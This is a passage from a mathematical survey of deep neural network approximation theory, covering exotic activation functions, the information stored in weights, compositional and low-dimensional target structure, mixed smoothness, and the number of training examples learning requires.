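Counting digits leads to a similar conclusion. A sigmoid network with depth of order ε^(-d/(4s)) would need at least order ε^(-3d/(4s)) digits per weight, the cube of its depth. Ignoring constants, for d/s = 4 and ε = 0.01 this means 100 layers and at least a million digits per weight. It is unknown whether any sigmoid network can use its digits this efficiently.

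### Activation functions with infinite VC dimension

Networks of fixed size can have infinite VC dimension if they use sine or, in some cases, the floor function, which rounds down to a whole number. The bump argument then gives no lower bound on size. Several of these networks also approximate well, unlike the functions cos(ax).

*Neural Network Approximation* describes a network with three hidden layers that reads stored digits in a single step. For s up to 1, it works as follows.

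1. *Find the cell.* Each unit in the first layer applies the floor function to 2^(N-1) · x_i, which gives the position of the input along one coordinate. A weighted sum combines these positions into a single whole number k that identifies the cell.
2. *Compute a shift.* One unit in the second layer computes 2^(k+1).
3. *Read the digits.* The third layer has N units. The j-th unit multiplies 2^(k+1) by a stored number a_j and outputs 1 if the fractional part of the result is at least 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

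The number a_j holds the j-th binary digit of the rescaled target value for every cell. Multiplying a_j by 2^(k+1) moves its binary point k + 1 places to the right, so the unit returns the next digit. The output layer adds the N digits with weights proportional to 2^(-j).

Suppose the line has four cells, numbered 0 to 3, with digits 0, 1, 1 and 0. The stored number is 0.00110 in binary, or 3/16. For an input in cell 1, the unit computes 4 · 3/16 = 3/4 and outputs 1. For an input in cell 3, it computes 16 · 3/16 = 3, whose fractional part is zero, and outputs 0.

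The uniform error is at most 3(2√d)^s · 2^(-sN). For Lipschitz functions of ten variables, N = 11 guarantees an error below 0.01 with three hidden layers of width at most 11 and 44 nonzero weights. But the cell numbers can be as large as about 2^109, so each a_j may need about 6 × 10^32 binary digits.

Shen and Yang (2020), in *Deep Network with Approximation Error Being Reciprocal of Width…*, use only ReLU and floor units. Networks of width max{d, 5N + 13} and depth 64dL + 3, where N and L are now free parameters, have a uniform error of at most

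3 · d^(s/2) · N^(-s√L).

At fixed width, the required depth is only of order log²(1/ε). In the same ten-dimensional example, N = 100 and L = 3 give a network with width 513 and 1,923 layers. A pure ReLU network of that width needs at least about 100,000 layers, by the argument comparing slope-1 pyramids with sign patterns.

Floor units have zero slope almost everywhere, so gradients can't pass through them during training. Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Neural Networks with ReLU-Sine-Exponential Activations Break Curse of Dimensionality in Approximation*, therefore replace the floor function with sine. Sine waves can produce every pattern of signs on the points 2, 4, 8 and so on, but not on an evenly spaced grid, so their network maps each grid cell to such a point by computing 2^k from the cell number k. A sine unit then recovers the digits encoded in a single frequency. For Lipschitz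 functions of ten variables, five hidden layers of width 200 give an averaged error of at most 0.01.

Even two sine units per layer greatly improve approximation. Zhang, Shen and Xu (2026), in *Layer-wise Geometric Approximation Rates for Deep Networks*, build networks in which all other units are ReLUs. For Lipschitz targets, each layer after the fourth halves the bound on the averaged error if the width is 8d + 4. In ten dimensions, 16 hidden layers of width 84 are enough for an error of 0.01. Adding layers leaves the earlier ones unchanged. However, the construction needs high frequencies and very precise weights, since layer 16 must encode the target's average value in each of 2^120 cells.

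Transformers benefit in the same way. *Transformers Can Overcome the Curse of Dimensionality* (Jiao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses one attention layer with a single softmax head. With ReLU and floor units in the feed-forward layers, order log(1/ε) of these layers are enough, each with width at most of order ε^(-2/s) log(1/ε). The exponent doesn't depend on the input dimension. With other activation functions, a constant width is enough. The construction uses the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which builds any continuous function of several variables from sums and compositions of functions of one variable. The lower bound for softmax Transformers by He and colleagues doesn't apply here because it requires ReLU feed-forward layers.

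### Where the cost goes

A network of fixed size can avoid the curse of dimensionality in its number of units, but the curse still applies to the information stored in its weights. If W is fixed, the condition b · W ≥ c · ε^(-d/s) implies that the number of digits per weight, b, must grow at least as fast as ε^(-d/s).

In September 2026, Li and colleagues proved a similar result for the size of the weights. It applies to every activation function that satisfies a Hölder condition on the whole real line, such as ReLU, sigmoid and sine. For networks of fixed depth and width N with weights of at most R, and for s up to 1, the worst-case averaged error is at least

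c · (N² log(eNR))^(-s/d).

The reason is again metric entropy. At fixed depth, a small change in the weights changes the output by at most a power of NR times a power of the change. The metric entropy is therefore at most of order N² log(NR/ε), and an accurate architecture needs at least ε^(-d/s). If the width is also fixed, this gives

log R ≥ c · ε^(-d/s).

For ten variables, ε = 0.01 and s = 1, the power on the right is 10^20. A weight whose logarithm is that large has about 4 × 10^19 digits before the decimal point.

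Large weights can't make a fixed-size network arbitrarily accurate with every activation function. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks with a fixed architecture can oscillate only a limited number of times along any line, whatever their weights, so their worst-case error stays above some positive constant. A periodic activation function can oscillate as often as necessary if a large enough weight multiplies its input.

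Li and colleagues design an activation function that reaches the lower bound. It equals 2^t - 1 for negative t and follows a triangular wave between 0 and 1 for positive t. A network with six hidden layers and at most 8d + 27 nonzero weights then achieves any averaged error ε with log R of order ε^(-d/s). With four hidden layers and at most 8d + 7 nonzero weights, log R has an extra factor of log(1/ε).

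Networks can also combine width and magnitude. With this activation function, networks of a suitable fixed depth achieve an error of order (N² log(eNR))^(-s/d) for every width N ≥ 2d + 3 and every R ≥ 1. For Lipschitz functions, 23 hidden layers are enough to achieve this rate in root-mean-square error. When R is very large, doubling the width reduces the error about as much as raising R to the fourth power.

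The bound on R doesn't apply to the floor function, which is discontinuous. The stored numbers a_j in the three-layer network are all below 1/2, and they hold the information in their digits after the point. Bit counts cover both cases. Cheng and colleagues count the total bits in all the weights and show that order ε^(-d/s) bits are necessary and sufficient for uniform error ε when s is at most 1.

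Their network has only d + 1 hidden units, d in the first layer and one in the second. They prove that for d ≥ 2, no feed-forward network with fewer hidden units can approximate every continuous function to any accuracy, whatever its depth and whichever locally integrable activation function it uses.

A simpler version needs an extra factor of log(1/ε) in the number of bits. Its activation function contains a list of the digits of every whole number in every base. The first layer finds the cell, and a weighted sum adds the cell's number to one very large stored integer. The sum gives the position in the list where the second layer finds the target value for that cell. The optimal version stores the differences between the target values of neighbouring cells, using one base-5 digit for each, and its activation function adds them up. A single unit therefore does the decoding that takes up most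 of the layers in a narrow ReLU network.

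## Are the functions met in practice as hard as the worst case?

A hypothetical ReLU network with W = 100 billion weights and L = 100 hidden layers would have a VC dimension of at most order WL log W, or about 4 × 10^14. If it approximates Lipschitz functions of d = 1,000 variables, the explicit bound of Shen, Yang and Zhang, error ≥ VCdim^(-1/d) / 9, gives a worst-case error of at least 0.107. The pyramids in their proof are 0.125 high at this size, so the zero function approximates them with an error of only 0.125. The unknown constant in the VC bound hardly matters, because the error bound depends on the thousandth root of the VC dimension. Multiplying the VC dimension by a billion would lower the error bound by only 2%.

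Slope-1 pyramids give a stronger result. With two cells per side there are 2^1000 ≈ 10^301 cells, and the pyramids are 1/4 high. The network can't shatter that many points, so its error on some target is at least 1/4, which is also the error of the zero function. Guaranteeing an error below 1/4 would take on the order of 10^150 weights, however they are arranged. The upper bounds don't give a useful guarantee at this size either. Goebbels (2022), in *On Sharpness of an Error Bound for Deep ReLU Network Approximation*, restates the guarantee of Shen, Yang and Zhang with its constants, and for d = 1,000 it allows for more than 10^481 units per layer.

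Trained networks nevertheless work well on images and text with thousands of input variables. Either their target functions have structure beyond Hölder smoothness, or the networks are accurate only where the data lie. Test scores can't distinguish these explanations, because they average over inputs from the same source as the training data.

In high dimensions, an approximation's average error can be far smaller than its uniform error. Nearly all the volume of a 1,000-dimensional cell lies close to its boundary, so the mean height of a pyramid is only 1/1,001 of its peak. Approximating the hard targets above by the zero function gives a uniform error of 1/4 but an average error of 0.00025. Good average performance is therefore compatible with the worst-case bound, and doesn't by itself show what structure the targets have.

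### Can a single function be hard?

Yarotsky proved in 2017 that a single fixed function can stay hard to approximate as the allowed error ε shrinks. The function needs order ε^(-d/(9s)) hidden units at a sequence of errors tending to zero, even if the architecture can depend on the function. The worst case would matter less if the hard target changed with every architecture and each fixed function eventually became easy.

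The proof first shows that there is a hard function for each accuracy ε. Every network with m hidden units fits inside one large network that has m layers of m units and all connections between different layers. This large network has order m^4 weights, but an architecture needs order ε^(-d/(2s)) weights to approximate every function in the Hölder ball to within ε. So if m is below order ε^(-d/(8s)), the ball contains a function that no network with m units can approximate to within ε.

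The second step combines these functions into a sum

f = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + a_3 f_3 + …,

in which a_k f_k is hard at accuracy 3ε_k. The coefficients shrink so fast that all terms after the k-th together change f by at most ε_k. Now suppose that every function were easy. Then both f and the sum of its first k - 1 terms would have small networks with error ε_k. Subtracting one network from the other would give a small network for a_k f_k, which is impossible. This step lowers the exponent slightly, from d/(8s) to d/(9s).

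Using a smaller network that contains every network with m units improves the exponent. One such network has the m units in order, one per layer, with connections to each unit from all earlier ones. It has only order m² weights. Its VC dimension is at most of order m³ (weights times units), so the same proof works for any exponent below d/(3s). No exponent above d/(2s) is possible, because narrow deep networks approximate the whole ball with order ε^(-d/(2s)) units.

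Goebbels instead fixes the sequence of architectures in advance and recovers the full exponent. For s below 1 and fixed width, there is a single function whose error stays above a constant times L^(-2s/d) at infinitely many depths L. Approximating this function to within ε therefore needs on the order of ε^(-d/(2s)) layers for some arbitrarily small values of ε. The theorem does not cover the Lipschitz case s = 1.

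Both proofs build their functions from infinitely many increasingly fine patterns. In 1,000 dimensions, even the coarsest pattern of pyramids has 2^1000 signs, and a typical pattern has no description much shorter than the full list of signs, which no computer could store. Any target function that a computer can evaluate must have a shorter description.

### Compositions of simple functions

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) show in *Position* that if a computer can evaluate a function in a number of steps polynomial in d, the function is a composition of polynomially many simpler ones, each with a small, fixed number of inputs. Their proof translates the computation into a circuit of logic gates, which ReLU units can reproduce exactly. For example, if a and b are each 0 or 1, σ(a + b - 1) is 1 only when both are 1.

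This theorem is very general, but it doesn't limit the size of the polynomial, and a circuit of gates may need a great many layers. Stronger conclusions require the components to be smooth and few levels deep. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, studies functions of this kind,

f = g_q ∘ … ∘ g_1 ∘ g_0,

in which each component of g_i has smoothness s_i and depends on at most t_i variables.

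Suppose f takes 1,024 inputs and combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on through ten levels. Each of the 1,023 components is a function of two variables that is Lipschitz with constant 1 in the maximum norm. A network can approximate each component separately. If each approximation has error at most δ, each level adds at most δ to the error, so the output is wrong by at most 10δ.

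For an overall error of ε = 0.01, each component needs an error of δ = 0.001. With d = 2 and s = 1, the depth scale for one component is δ^(-1) = 1,000 layers. A network that computes the levels in order, with the components of each level in parallel, uses about 10,000 layers, ignoring constants. For general Lipschitz functions of 1,024 variables, the depth scale ε^(-d/(2s)) is 10^1024.

The ratio t/s of the hardest component thus replaces d/s. The exponent cannot be smaller here, because the class contains every Lipschitz function of the first two inputs alone. The constants can still be large. If the components have Lipschitz constant 2, each level doubles the error from the level before, and the output error can reach 1,023δ instead of 10δ.

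Components that are rougher than Lipschitz cost more. If the last step is a square root, an error of 0.0001 in its input can become 0.01 in its output. Schmidt-Hieber therefore replaces s_i by an effective smoothness,

s_i* = s_i · min(s_(i+1), 1) · … · min(s_q, 1).

Additive functions f_1(x_1) + … + f_d(x_d) are an especially easy case. They involve all d variables, but a network can add the d terms exactly, so the exponent is the same as for a function of one variable.

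Most of the weights in Schmidt-Hieber's networks are zero. *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression* (Kohler and Langer, 2019) obtains similar results for fully connected networks, including networks of fixed width whose depth grows.

Evidence that real targets have this form is mostly indirect. Schmidt-Hieber calls it only "conceivable" for problems on which networks perform well. Danhofer and colleagues point to convolutional networks, whose units each take input from a small patch of an image, and to a study of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, its internal activity represented Texas before it produced "Austin". That is evidence about how one network computes an answer, but it doesn't bound the number of variables or the smoothness of the steps in general.

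### Inputs on a low-dimensional set

Even an unstructured target can be easy to approximate if the inputs fill only a small part of the cube. Suppose 1,000 sensors monitor a machine whose state depends on four quantities. The readings then lie on a four-dimensional surface, and the number of cubes of side r needed to cover it grows like r^(-4) instead of r^(-1000) as r shrinks. When this number grows like r^(-k), k is called the Minkowski dimension. It equals the ordinary dimension for smooth surfaces, but is also defined for fractals.

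In *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions*, Nagler and Langer prove that k/s replaces d/s in the exponent. At fixed width, a depth of order ε^(-k/(2s)) times √(log(1/ε)) is enough for uniform error ε on the set. For the sensors, with s = 1 and ε = 0.01, the factor ε^(-k/(2s)) is 10^4. The exponent cannot be improved in general, because the set could be a k-dimensional face of the cube, where the usual bump argument applies.

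The network has to recognise about 10^8 occupied cells among 10^2000. The occupied cells need not follow a regular pattern, so a cell's coordinates don't give its place in a stored list. Nagler and Langer's network therefore stores the cells' addresses along with their values, much as the memorisation networks of Vardi and colleagues do.

This generality adds a logarithmic factor to the metric entropy if one architecture has to work for every set of dimension k. The occupied cells can be scattered across the cube, far from one another, so the target can take very different values in neighbouring occupied cells. Each value then needs about log(1/ε) digits instead of a fixed number. Nagler and Langer show that this factor is unavoidable.

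A small amount of noise in the inputs doesn't change the depth scale. If noise can move each sensor reading by up to δ, the inputs fill a 1,000-dimensional region, but the number of cubes of side r needed to cover them is still of order r^(-k) for r ≥ 3δ. With cells of side 0.01, this allows noise of up to 0.003.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Minkowski Dimension of Deep Nonparametric Regression*, go further and discard a set of rare inputs with total probability τ. They cover the rest with cubes of side r and define the effective dimension p so that the number of cubes is r^(-p). Networks with on the order of ε^(-p/s) nonzero weights then achieve a mean squared error of at most ε² + 4τ.

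For example, let the inputs be independent Gaussian variables with standard deviations 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Keep only inputs within 4.7 standard deviations in each of the first ten coordinates, which discards about 0.003% of them. With cubes of side 0.01, the first coordinate needs 940 intervals, the second 470, the third 235, and every coordinate after the tenth needs only one. The total is about 2 × 10^16 cubes, so p is about 8, whether there are twenty coordinates or a million. As the cubes shrink, p rises slowly.

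For real data, Nagler and Langer cite a 2019 study in which Ansuini and colleagues found that the hidden layers of trained networks concentrate their outputs on low-dimensional sets. Danhofer and colleagues caution that real data often deviate from a smooth surface. Low dimension also explains little by itself unless the dimension is very low. For Lipschitz targets on a 20-dimensional set, the depth scale at ε = 0.1 is already 10^10.

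### Mixed smoothness

Ordinary smoothness limits how fast a function changes in any direction. Mixed smoothness α also limits changes in several coordinates at once. For α = 2, it bounds the derivative taken twice in every coordinate, which has order 2d.

Comparing bump sizes shows how much mixed smoothness helps. Under ordinary smoothness s, a bump on a cube of volume V has side V^(1/d) and height of order V^(s/d). Under mixed smoothness α, a bump on a box of volume V has height of order V^α, whatever the box's shape. A bump of height ε therefore needs a volume of about ε^(1/α), and only about ε^(-1/α) boxes of one shape fit in the domain. The exponent 1/α replaces d/s, so at fixed width the bump argument requires a depth of order ε^(-1/(2α)), with a constant that depends on d.

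However, the boxes can have many shapes, and an approximation has to handle them all. *Deep ReLU neural networks in high-dimensional approximation* (Dũng and Nguyen, 2021) gives the usual complexity as ε^(-1/α) · log^(d-1)(1/ε), with an unspecified constant that depends on d. The table uses smoothness 2 and ε = 0.0001. Its last column counts the boxes of volume 2^(-7), about 0.01, whose side lengths are powers of 1/2.

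| Dimension d | Ordinary smoothness, ε^(-d/2) | Mixed smoothness, usual formula | Mixed smoothness, boxes of all shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^8 | 8 × 10^4 | 2 × 10^4 |
| 10 | 10^20 | 5 × 10^10 | 10^6 |
| 1,000 | 10^2000 | 10^965 | 3 × 10^19 |

In 1,000 dimensions, the usual formula overstates the number of boxes by more than 900 orders of magnitude, so it is useless for large d unless the constant is explicit.

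Dũng and Nguyen work out this dependence for functions that vanish on the boundary of the cube. Their error measure includes errors in the slope, which changes the exponent from 1/α to 1/(α - 1). Networks with depth of order log d · log(1/ε) need at most

C · B^(-d) · ε^(-1/(α-1)) · log(1/ε)

nonzero weights, where C does not depend on d. For many versions of the error measure, B is above 1 once d is large, so the bound falls as d grows.

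The networks can be this small partly because the target functions are themselves small. If a function vanishes on the boundary and its derivative of order 2d is at most 1, the function is at most 8^(-d), or about 10^(-9) in ten dimensions, so the zero function already approximates it very accurately. Dũng and Nguyen make the same objection to an earlier result for this class. Their own lower bound, for networks with depth of order log(1/ε), contains the factor 24^(-d/(α-1)), so for α = 2 and d = 10 it is trivial until ε is below about 10^(-14).

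Dũng and Nguyen cite a proof that solutions of the electronic Schrödinger equation have mixed smoothness, and they describe other differential equations whose solutions have it too. There is no similar evidence for images or text. Whether a function has mixed smoothness also depends on the choice of axes. For example, a single ReLU unit σ(x_1 + … + x_d - c) has its crease along a diagonal, so its mixed smoothness is only 1/d, which brings the exponent 1/α back to d.

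### Learning takes more than a suitable network

The number of training examples needed in the worst case also grows exponentially with the input dimension d. With n noisy examples of a function with smoothness s, the best possible worst-case mean squared error is of order n^(-2s/(2s+d)), so reaching a root-mean-square error of ε takes order ε^(-(2 + d/s)) examples.

This number arises because the cube has about ε^(-d/s) cells in which the target can vary independently, and averaging away the noise in each cell takes about ε^(-2) examples. A network can encode the values of many cells in one weight, but each example gives information about only one cell.

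The table compares the two requirements for Lipschitz targets and ε = 0.01, without constants.

| Dimension d | Depth scale at fixed width | Noisy examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10^8 |
| 4 | 10^4 | 10^12 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 10^24 |

For unstructured targets, the amount of data is likely to limit accuracy long before depth does. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images of 50,176 pixels each. For Lipschitz targets, the worst-case squared error shrinks as n^(-2/(2+d)), where n is the number of images and d is the number of pixels. Here that factor is 0.9994, so a million images would give almost no improvement over one.

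Nagler proves that ReLU networks attain the best rate without the logarithmic factors in earlier guarantees. For s = 1 and d = 10, a factor of (log n)^4 makes an error bound increase with the number of examples n until n exceeds 10^10.

Structure reduces the number of examples needed as well as the depth. For the ten-level composition of two-variable functions, the rate is n^(-1/2) up to logarithmic factors, so reaching ε = 0.01 takes about 10^8 examples instead of 10^2052. Schmidt-Hieber shows that this rate is the best possible for such compositions, and that not every method attains it. For functions of the form h(x_1 + … + x_d) with h of smoothness at most 1, estimates built from wavelets (a standard set of localised waves) can't converge faster than the slow rate for d variables.

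The depth in this theorem grows only with log n. The condition in Schmidt-Hieber and Vu's *Correction to "Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function"* requires about 450 layers for the ten-level composition with a million examples, if the network is wide enough. *Analysis of the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network* (2020) replaces ReLU with a smooth activation function and attains the same kind of rate with a fixed number of layers.

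Even if a small network can express the target, learning it to within a small error everywhere can require a huge number of samples. Divide the ten-dimensional cube into 24^10 cells, and let the target be either zero or a single slope-1 pyramid in one cell. A ReLU network with 11 hidden layers of width 20 can compute any of these targets exactly. But a learner who sees fewer than 24^10 ≈ 6 × 10^13 values, even without noise, may find only zeros and can't tell whether an unseen cell contains a pyramid. Any function the learner chooses will then have an error of at least half the pyramid's height, or 0.0104, for at least one possible target.

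Grohs and Voigtlaender proved in 2021 that this gap between expressing and learning is general. They considered functions that ReLU networks approximate at a fast rate as the number of weights grows, and algorithms that may choose their m sample points adaptively or at random. In the worst case, the uniform error of any such algorithm falls no faster than about m^(-1/d), however fast the networks' approximation rate is. The limit is less severe for averaged error, since missing one pyramid barely changes the average.

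Even with enough examples, finding the weights may take too long. The theorems on regression assume that training comes close to the smallest possible error on the examples, and Schmidt-Hieber's error bound adds a term for any shortfall. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali that shows how serious the shortfall can be. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), then no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all circuits of a certain polynomial size from examples. The obstacle is computing time, since a polynomial number of examples determines such a circuit well enough for accurate prediction.

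Some compositions are much easier to learn. One example is the staircase function x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3, with inputs of ±1, where each term is the previous one multiplied by a new variable. Abbe and colleagues proved in 2021 that gradient descent, applied layer by layer to a specially designed network, learns such functions in polynomial time, because learning each term helps the network learn the next. Training examples of intermediate results can help in a similar way. Danhofer and colleagues argue that a learner can learn any efficiently computable function if it has training data for every component, and they conjecture that this is why language models benefit from writing out their reasoning steps. It is not yet known how much of this intermediate information is necessary, or when gradient descent can discover the components without it.
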